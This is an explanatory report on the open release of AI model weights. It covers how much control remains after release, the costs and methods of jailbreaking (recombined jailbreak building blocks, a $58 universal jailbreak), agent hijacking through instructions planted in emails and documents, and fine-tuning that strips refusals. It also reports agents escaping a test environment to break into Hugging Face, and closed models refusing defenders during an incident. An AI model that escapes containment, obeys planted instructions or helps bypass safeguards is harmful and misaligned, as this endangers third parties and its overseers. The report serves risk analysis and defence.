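# How open release of AI models affects control over AI risks, the spread of economic gains, and AI labs' profits

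## What an open release of an AI model is

In an open release, a developer publishes an AI model's weights for anyone to download. Weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights, enough hardware and some freely available software can run their own copy of the model. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai release their main models this way, and the American companies OpenAI, Meta and Amazon release some of theirs. Anthropic keeps its weights private and sells access to its models. Governments and companies argue about open release because it affects how far anyone can control a model's risks, how widely its economic benefits spread and how much its developer earns.

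Running a model means loading its weights into a computer's memory and calculating a response to the user's input. Most people leave this to the developer and use either a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the developer's computers and receive the responses. A closed model is available to outsiders only through such a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download, run and modify. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. It can add abilities, but it can also weaken safeguards, the measures meant to stop people using a model for harm. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by a firm of software-industry analysts, the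 usual method is to send the stronger model millions of questions and use its answers as training material. Google makes its small Gemma models from its larger Gemini models in this way, though many developers forbid competitors to distill their models.

### Degrees of openness

A company can give outsiders different levels of access to an AI model, from none at all to everything needed to rebuild it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes seven, and the table uses these. The last example in the table comes from Solaiman.

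| Degree of openness | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Adapt the model while the weights stay with the developer | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable weights | Run, copy and alter the model on their own machines | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
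| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Study and repeat the training as well, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, without limits | The same, for any purpose | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

The most important step in opening a model is making its weights downloadable. Until then, the developer controls the computers running the model, so it can watch what customers do, refuse some requests and close accounts. Afterwards, other people can run their own copies, which the developer cannot recall.

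A developer can also choose when to release a model and to whom. In a staged release, it releases the model in steps and looks for misuse between them. In a vetted (or "gated") release, it gives access only to people it has approved. Vetting is easier to enforce while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Policy researchers call this arrangement structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes as offering a model's capabilities through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke permission. If the developer shares the weights themselves, an approved researcher can send the files to a colleague. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI began to release in stages in 2022. The company offered a hosted version first, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

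### Open weights, open source and licences

Most open-weight models are not open source, though companies and journalists often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Under its definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Very few developers publish all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the required data information. It does mention a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the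 weights, the data and the training code.

A user who has only a model's weights can run and alter it but can't retrain it from scratch or look up what it learned from, which makes its faults harder to explain. The missing parts matter less for questions of risk. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that the weights are what someone needs to repurpose a model, and they define the models they are concerned with by whether the weights are available, whatever else the developer publishes.

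A licence can restrict how people use a model that anyone can download. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it used the permissive MIT licence but added a clause requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the name "Kimi K2". People on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list debated whether that clause went too far. The licence for Kimi K3, quoted in Willison (2026), is much stricter. A business that sells access to models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any twelve months. The technology blog Interconnected called this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already passes it. So anyone can download K3, but the companies best placed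 to serve it to large numbers of people need Moonshot's consent. Willison credits Moonshot for consistently saying "open weight" and not claiming to be open source.

These terms probably restrain companies with revenue to lose far more than they restrain people intent on misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited it. RedMonk also notes that most open licences rest on copyright, and that the law is unsettled on whether copyright covers weights at all.

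### What it takes to run a download

Hardware is often the tighter limit. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, another word for weights. At four bits (half a byte) each, they fill about 1.4 terabytes, and Willison puts the published files at 1.56 terabytes. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). This greatly reduces calculation but saves little memory, because different tokens use different parameters and the machine has to keep all of them available. According to the cloud vendor Thunder Compute, Moonshot recommends using 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, to serve K3 to customers.

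*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) priced one such chip, Nvidia's H100, at about $25,000 in early 2025. Sixty-four of them would have cost $1.6 million before servers and electricity. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about a seventh of K3's size, needed at least eight, which would have cost $200,000. The paper therefore distinguishes release, which makes a model available, from access, which depends on whether people have the money, equipment and skill to use it.

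Most users of a large open model won't own the machines needed to run it. They can rent computers in the cloud and load the weights there, or pay a hosting company that runs the model for many customers at once. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, seven hosts were offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, most at Moonshot's own price. Small models are much easier to run. Solaiman and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 that works on a personal computer.

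### A short history

Open release was common in the early years of the field. The image classifier AlexNet in 2012 and OpenAI's first GPT language model in 2018 both came with their weights, as RedMonk recalls. OpenAI changed its approach in 2019 with GPT-2. Citing worries about spam and offensive output, it held back the full model, then published four sizes of it, smallest first, over nine months while it studied the possible harms with outside partners. Its next model, GPT-3, was available only through an API. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of Llama to researchers who applied, but the weights soon leaked online. The Verge reported the leak, and *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a legal study of the industry, cites it. Meta published the next versions for general download. At first, they performed well below the best closed models. On a composite of four tests by the research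 firm SemiAnalysis, which counts the best result of each period as 100, Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7.

DeepSeek closed most of that distance. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, scored 94.1 on the same composite, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In January 2025 it released R1, which performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's model for step-by-step reasoning, on a number of benchmarks. That August, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, its first since GPT-2. Chinese labs then released several strong models in the middle of 2026. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* ranked GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, as the best open model in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the same summer. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* still ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in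 cybersecurity ability.

As of 3 December 2026, the leading closed model on public sale is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models of different dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, first among open-weight models, with 337. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, leads the American open-weight models with 323. A single index doesn't show how much results vary between tests. In the results that Amazon (2026) published alongside Ergo, K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, ahead of two current closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). On Terminal-Bench Science it scored 35.7, far behind Claude Opus 5.5 (61.2) and GPT-6 Astra (67.9).

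### The lag

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the time an open-weight model takes to match a level of ability that a closed model has reached. During that time, people who defend against misuse can prepare for abilities they have already seen in the closed model, and the closed lab can charge for a level of ability that nobody offers for free.

Raschka calculates the lag between open and closed models from the day *R* on which an open-weight model with score *s* has its weights made public, and the day *C*(*s*) on which a publicly available closed model first scored *s* or more. The lag at release is *R* − *C*(*s*). On a later day *t*, if no better open model has appeared, the lag has grown to *t* − *C*(*s*). For example, if a closed model reaches a certain score on 1 January and an open one matches it on 1 April, the lag at release is three months. If that model is still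 the best open one on 1 June, the lag is then five months. Because the lag grows each day and drops when a stronger open model arrives, a figure for it means little without a date.

A figure for how far an open model lags also means little unless the test is specified, since K3.1 Pro did very differently on the two tests in Amazon's results. Raschka notes that labs may have reached a given score earlier with models they kept private. An open model can therefore be further behind the best model in existence than behind the best one on sale.

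It can also be unclear when an open model counts as released, because its developer may sell access before publishing the weights. Moonshot sold access to K3 from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In October, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the hosted version of K3.1 Pro and promised the weights by 4 November. Closed labs face a cheaper rival as soon as the hosted version goes on sale, but anyone who wants a copy that nobody monitors has to wait for the weights.

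### Three separate questions

Any release of an AI model raises three separate questions. The first is whether people will still be able to detect, limit or reverse the harm the model does once it is in use. The second is how widely its economic gains will spread, between companies and consumers and between rich and poor countries. The third is how much of the value it creates its developer will keep as profit. A decision that helps on one count may hurt on another. A developer that puts a capable model behind a vetted service can cut off abusers, but it also shuts out every honest user it has not approved. Moonshot's licence for K3 protects the company's revenue and may well slow the model's spread, but it does almost nothing to restrain a criminal who downloads the files. If a model is too weak to be dangerous, open release can spread the gains with little risk to safety, whatever the effect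 on the developer's income.

People with the same top priority can still disagree about openness, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found when it sorted the arguments by the priorities behind them. Some people who put safety first favour open models because more people can examine them and fix their faults. Some who put innovation first think the benefits are exaggerated, because many people who could download a model lack the means to do much with it.

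## Which controls over a model survive its release

Controllability is how far someone can still detect, limit or reverse the harm from a model after it has gone into use. It depends on six controls: vetting users before they get access, monitoring what they do, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, banning accounts, repairing safeguards that turn out to be weak, and withdrawing the model. Most of these belong to whoever controls the computers that run the model.

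The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists much the same controls in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and concludes that a developer who publishes weights loses these controls permanently. This is true for copies on private machines, but a company that hosts an open model for others has nearly all the controls a closed developer would have, at least over its own customers. The table shows who has each control and why.

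| Lever | Closed model | Open-weight model on a host's computers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vet users | Developer, because it opens the accounts | Host, though a rejected customer can try another host | Nobody, because anyone can fetch the files or pass them on |
| Monitor use | Developer, because every request reaches its computers | Host, for the same reason | Only the person running it |
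| Filter inputs and outputs | Developer, on its own computers | Host, if it chooses to add filters | Only the person running it, who can also remove the filter |
| Ban accounts | Developer | Host, from its own service | Nobody, because there are no accounts |
| Repair safeguards | Developer, for all users at once | Host, for the copy it runs | Only the person running it: the developer can publish a better version, but the old one still works |
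| Withdraw the model | Developer, for everyone | Host, from its own service | Nobody: a download site can delete its own files but not other people's |

A company that hosts an open model has less control over its use than it appears to. Several companies may serve the same model, as with Kimi K3, so a customer banned by one can open an account with another, or rent a machine and load the weights there. A ban stops only people who won't make the effort to switch. That may be many people, but probably few of those who planned to do harm.

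Once a model has been downloaded, most of the remaining control over that copy lies outside the model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that people still have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, or run them on rented cloud servers, and that US law can reach the businesses providing these services, though not their offshore equivalents. Investigators can also sometimes trace a copy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists methods for inferring which original model a modified version came from, and for watermarking weights so that copies stay recognisable after changes. These methods would help investigators identify the model used in an attack, but wouldn't stop the attack.

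*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, sorts current practice into five measures: filtering the training data, further training of the finished model, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before deployment. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor use or control access. The effects of data filtering and further training remain in the released model unless someone trains them out. Evaluation happens beforehand whether or not the weights are published, but it matters much more when the developer can't correct a mistake later.

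Anyone who can control how a model is used can also restrict honest users. If a developer withdraws a closed model, customers who have built products on it can do nothing about it. According to AISI, one benefit of open weights is that a provider can't change or retire them. Bianco (2026), writing for the security company Cisco Talos in *The safety penalty*, complains that the restrictions on closed models slow defenders down in the middle of an incident, while attackers work without any.

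### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Most controls over a model exist because of misuse, the deliberate use of a model to do harm. People who misuse a model have a strong reason to switch off any safeguard that gets in their way, and nobody can stop them when the model runs on their own machine. Open release therefore reduces control over misuse more than over any other risk.

Accidents are different, because the operator wants the safeguards to work. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can log every request, filter the answers and turn the machine off. It can also keep a version it has tested, which a supplier can't change. But if the developer finds a dangerous fault, it can only publish a corrected version. It can't install the correction for anyone, and it may not know who is running the old version. Open models may also be less safe to begin with. *New Independent Tracker Finds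 Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks by themselves, with the open-weight models faring worst.

A model may also act against its operators' wishes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of the open-weight model Beam, describes the extreme case, in which the model resists correction and its operators can no longer dependably assess, observe, steer, contain or stop it. Open release leaves operators able to switch a model off, but it increases the number of operators, and some of them will be careless. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* makes this argument about people outside the big labs who build powerful systems on capable open models without even baseline precautions. The essay says this may be a far more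 likely way to lose control than a failure inside a lab, and that researchers have largely neglected it.

There is also a serious argument that open weights reduce this risk. Some safety research requires access to the weights, because researchers can't study or alter the calculations inside a model by sending it questions. AISI says this applies to some of its Model Transparency team's work. A closed lab's staff can study their own models this way, but most outsiders can't. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* concludes that, all else equal, open-weight models reduce the danger of extremely capable AI systems taking over from humans, because they speed up safety research somewhat more than other work and make society more aware of what AI can do.

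The importance of this research benefit depends on whether researchers need the most capable model to be open, or only a fairly capable one. If findings from a year-old model carry over to new ones, the benefit gives little reason to publish the weights of a model with dangerous abilities. If they don't carry over, getting the benefit requires releasing the dangerous model. The benefit also doesn't reduce misuse, so a person who mostly fears AI takeover and a person who mostly fears criminals can agree on all the facts above and still disagree about a release.

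Keeping a model closed also does not guarantee that it will act safely. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how, in the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not published the weights and had every control listed in the table. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), Hugging Face used an open-weight model to defend itself after a commercial model refused to help.

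### What testers found in GLM-5.2

Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 is a good test of how much control remains in the weights themselves. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it tasks in offensive cybersecurity and in dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in ability.

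The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got more mixed results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, with no extra filters. It ran the American models with all the safeguards ordinary customers encounter, including any separate programs the developer uses to screen requests.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 cyber requests, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. CAISI had tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on each model. The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. But the model refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, where it works for up to 300 turns to build an attack from a known flaw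 in browser software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones.

GLM-5.2 tends to refuse when a request states a harmful purpose and to comply when much the same work is presented as a technical job. SaferAI's tasks were probably closer to technical jobs, which would help explain why the model refused none of the ten. If so, someone who wants to misuse the model hardly needs a jailbreak, because they can leave out their motive. However, all ten tasks came from the same benchmark, and zero refusals in ten is statistically compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about a quarter.

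The comparison is also between the bare weights of GLM-5.2 and finished American products. That is appropriate for someone who intends to run GLM-5.2 privately, but it is a poor guide to the service Z.ai runs on its own computers, where the company can add filters. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's API might produce different results.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. It planted instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, drawing on 31 public attacks to pursue four malicious goals. None of the attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious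 goal and one way of delivering the instructions.

I expect resistance to hijacking to be more valuable than refusals in a downloaded copy of a model, because the operator would be the victim of a hijacking and so has no wish to remove that resistance.

Refusals protect third parties from the operator, but the operator can remove this protection. CAISI tested the model only with its built-in safeguards in place, so it describes its misuse results as a lower bound.

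### How strong closed control is

The developer of a closed model can screen requests, ban users and patch weaknesses, but it may do these things badly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested the safeguards of four leading closed models. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote software that recombined them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models. They then estimated how much an attacker with this software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity.

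Researchers spent $58 to find an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field they tested, and $24 to find one for cybersecurity alone. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

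Developers can repair the controls on any closed model, but only some of those controls are strong. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found has a known defence that another company already uses. xAI and Google could therefore strengthen their controls, but they had not adopted all of these defences by July 2026. Investment seems to make controls stronger. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes tests in which every system eventually broke, but the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Nobody can increase that time for copies of an open-weight model that are already on other people's machines.

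A developer can patch a model only after noticing the problem, and the patch does not take back instructions that someone has already extracted. As FAR.AI observes, someone refused by one model will probably try several others, so the best-defended model does little for public safety while the safeguards on a comparably able one can be broken for $58.

A closed model stays closed only as long as its developer keeps the weights secure. A thief who copies them has what any downloader of an open model has, and the developer's controls don't apply to that copy. They still apply to everyone else, and the damage may stay contained if the thief keeps the model private. If the thief posts the files, the model becomes open-weight without its developer deciding to release it. The leak of Meta's first Llama model in 2023 had much the same effect.

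Control suffers less when someone with an approved account resells access to people the developer would have turned away. Vetting fails because the developer knows the reseller but not the reseller's customers. A ban lasts only until the reseller opens another account. But the requests still pass through the developer's computers, so the developer can still monitor and filter them, and its patches reach the reseller's customers too.

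Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thinks this overrates the closed labs' controls. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) argues that the power to revoke access is in the API contract, not the model, so it applies only to a lab's own customers, and the people the labs warn about were never customers. The point about contracts is correct, but the claim about customers seems too strong, since an attacker who spends $58 on breaking Grok 4.5 is a customer of xAI. Still, the objection becomes stronger as open models improve, because a banned customer can then switch to one of them. A closed lab's controls are most useful during the lag, for abilities that no open-weight model yet has.

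### Why irreversibility favours waiting

Since a developer can't take back published weights, it may be better to learn more before publishing them, even if the delay has drawbacks. The following example uses invented numbers and arbitrary units to show when waiting is worthwhile.

Suppose that releasing a model now yields a benefit of 10, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and causes harm *H*. The expected value of releasing now is 10 − 0.1*H*. The developer could instead wait for a test that shows whether the model is dangerous. If the model is safe, the developer releases it late, for a benefit of 8. If it is dangerous, the developer doesn't release it, and the value is 0. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which exceeds 10 − 0.1*H* when *H* is greater than 28.

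If the developer could withdraw the model after a tenth of the harm had occurred, as a closed lab might, releasing now would be worth 10 − 0.01*H*, assuming the benefit stays the same. Waiting would then be better only if *H* exceeded 280, which is ten times the threshold for a model that can't be withdrawn, even though the chance of danger is the same in both cases.

Real tests are not conclusive, however. Suppose the test catches a dangerous model with probability *d* and never flags a safe one as dangerous. If it misses a dangerous model, the developer releases that model late and gets 8 − *H*. The value of waiting becomes 7.2 + 0.1(1 − *d*)(8 − *H*), so waiting is better when *H* is greater than 8 + 20/*d*. This threshold is again 28 for a perfect test, but it rises to 48 for a test that catches half of all dangerous models and 108 for one that catches a fifth. A test that catches nothing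 never justifies the delay. False alarms also raise the threshold. If the test that catches half also flags one safe model in ten, waiting is better only when *H* is above 62.4.

For open-weight models, *d* is probably well below 1. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the three main ways of testing for misuse: automated question sets and tasks, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. All three test the model as it is at the time. Once the weights are public, other people can fine-tune it into something the testers never saw. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) therefore calls for evaluations that include such modifications. AISI also says that its tests probably slightly underestimate what open models can do, because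 it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

Waiting also sacrifices less of the benefit if the delay is short and the developer sells hosted access while it tests. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. If a delay of that length, with hosted access on sale, preserves a benefit of 9.5 instead of 8, then with a conclusive test waiting is better once *H* exceeds 14.5, leaving aside any harm done through the hosted version. With a test that catches only one dangerous model in five, the threshold is 34.5, about the same as for the delay that preserves 8 with a test that catches four in five. So a short delay that preserves most of the benefit can be worthwhile even though two weeks of testing will miss a good deal.

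The calculation assumes that nobody else publishes a comparable model while the developer waits. If a competitor does, the developer has given up part of the benefit and prevented much less than *H*.

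## Whether safeguards can be built into the weights

Once a model runs on someone else's computer, the developer's only remaining safeguards there are those in the weights. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, or try to keep it from learning the harmful material. A model trained to refuse still has the harmful knowledge, and a modest amount of further training can get the model to reveal it. If the model never had the knowledge, an attacker has to teach it to the model, which takes suitable training material and some expertise.

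### Refusal training

A language model learns most of what it knows by training on a very large amount of text. To teach it to refuse, the developer later trains it on harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This changes how the model responds but removes very little of what it has learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that the abilities return quickly with more training.

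OpenAI got the same result when it tried to defeat the safeguards of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that an additional round of training brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero and left its general ability intact. In 2026, AISI found that safeguards barely affected its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but too inconsistently to hinder the tests.

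Refusals can also disappear by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents may therefore make the model less safe without knowing it.

### Training against tampering

Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to undo. One technique, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal calculations but ordinary material does not. The aim is to make the model unable to produce a harmful answer, rather than just train it to withhold one. Researchers sometimes combine this with latent adversarial training, in which they alter the model's internal calculations to push it towards harmful behaviour and train it to behave well anyway.

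The results have been poor. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that attackers could consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps (updates of the weights). They left one well-known method, TAR, out of their own experiments because previous tests had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. In their experiments, circuit breaking did well against cleverly worded prompts but quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. Because harmless training was enough to disable it, circuit breaking is unlikely to hold up against someone trying to remove it.

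### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues thought these methods failed because they were applied after the model had learned the dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on unfiltered data and others on data from which they had removed hazardous biology.

Their filter has two stages. A program searches each document for technical terms associated with dangerous biology, and more than 90% of documents contain too few to need further review. A small language model then screens the rest to determine which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For the main phase of training, the researchers were stricter and removed every document the term search had flagged, about 8% of the total.

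The researchers measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology that serve as a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge. A model can score 46% without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

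The researchers then trained the filtered models on relevant scientific text to teach them what the filtering had left out. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on the Wikipedia text that undid circuit breaking had no effect on them.

This is a large improvement, but the attack took only two Nvidia chips and about 17 hours. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the teaching material to be harder to obtain. The WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material may take considerably more expertise to assemble. No one yet knows how much of it an attacker would need.

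Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. Circuit breaking helped because it also disrupted the model's use of the abstract, but none of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied texts. This matters for agents that can search the web, since they may find the missing facts with a single query. If the facts are that easy to find, the model adds little danger, because a person could look them up without it. The weakness is probably more serious when the hard part is combining scattered findings, which a capable model may do much better than a novice.

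Filtering training data seems to work for removing facts but not tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic and generally harmful text, and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A tendency to be abusive, or to go along with a harmful request, doesn't require such knowledge and can come from almost anywhere in the data. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping it would displace the truth, but this didn't improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

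All this evidence comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters and can work on a task for hours. A model like that may be able to use the ordinary biology left in its training data to reconstruct some of what a filter removed. AISI has set out unsolved problems in training, safeguarding, auditing and access for open models. It says no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could reduce the risk.

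### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

A developer that can't prevent tampering can still test what tampering could achieve. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, by training the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the test, assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

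According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether such an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

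The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. It remained below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It never outperformed o3 in hacking. Both models failed every attack on a simulated network unless the testers gave them hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, and the company published the weights.

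The comparison with other open models probably overstates how far ahead gpt-oss was, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same malicious training. But their attack may have been weaker than a real one. They had little specialised data, gave the model fairly simple tools, and didn't try to restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

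The hacking result also depended on the model being poor at long tasks. Most of its failures came from mismanaging its time, struggling with its tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches, rather than from problems with security itself, and extra training in hacking scarcely helped. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so a similar test in 2026 could easily come out differently. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that a series of releases could reach it even if each one added little.

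One result in their paper suggests that a filter has to be thorough to achieve much. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several sets of biology data. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a fact from half as many documents, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all the relevant ones.

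### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to remove a dangerous skill, finding and exploiting software flaws, from a leading model. It had noticed that its models got steadily better at this with longer training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

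It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model had three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

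So without the removal the score would have risen by 57.2 points, and the removal prevented 9.5 of those, about a sixth. The rest of the rise presumably came from the model getting better at programming and at long tasks in general. Moonshot also started from K3, which it had already trained and published, so it could leave security material out of the later training but couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. Filtering may also be poorly suited to hacking, because writing an attack draws on much the same skills as writing and debugging any other program, whereas dangerous biology is a fairly distinct body of facts.

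The 9.5 points are probably also easier to restore than the missing biology knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*. They correspond to practice that the model missed, and the many public examples of software flaws and their fixes could supply it.

The cut put K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test and which K3.1 Pro would otherwise have beaten. This fits Moonshot's stated principle for the release, that open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. Moonshot said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Such a limit rises whenever the closed labs release a stronger model. It gives defenders some time to prepare, but sets no level of ability that would be too dangerous to publish.

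### GLM-5.3

Two months earlier, by contrast, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety work. Axios reports that the company let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments during the delay. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August.

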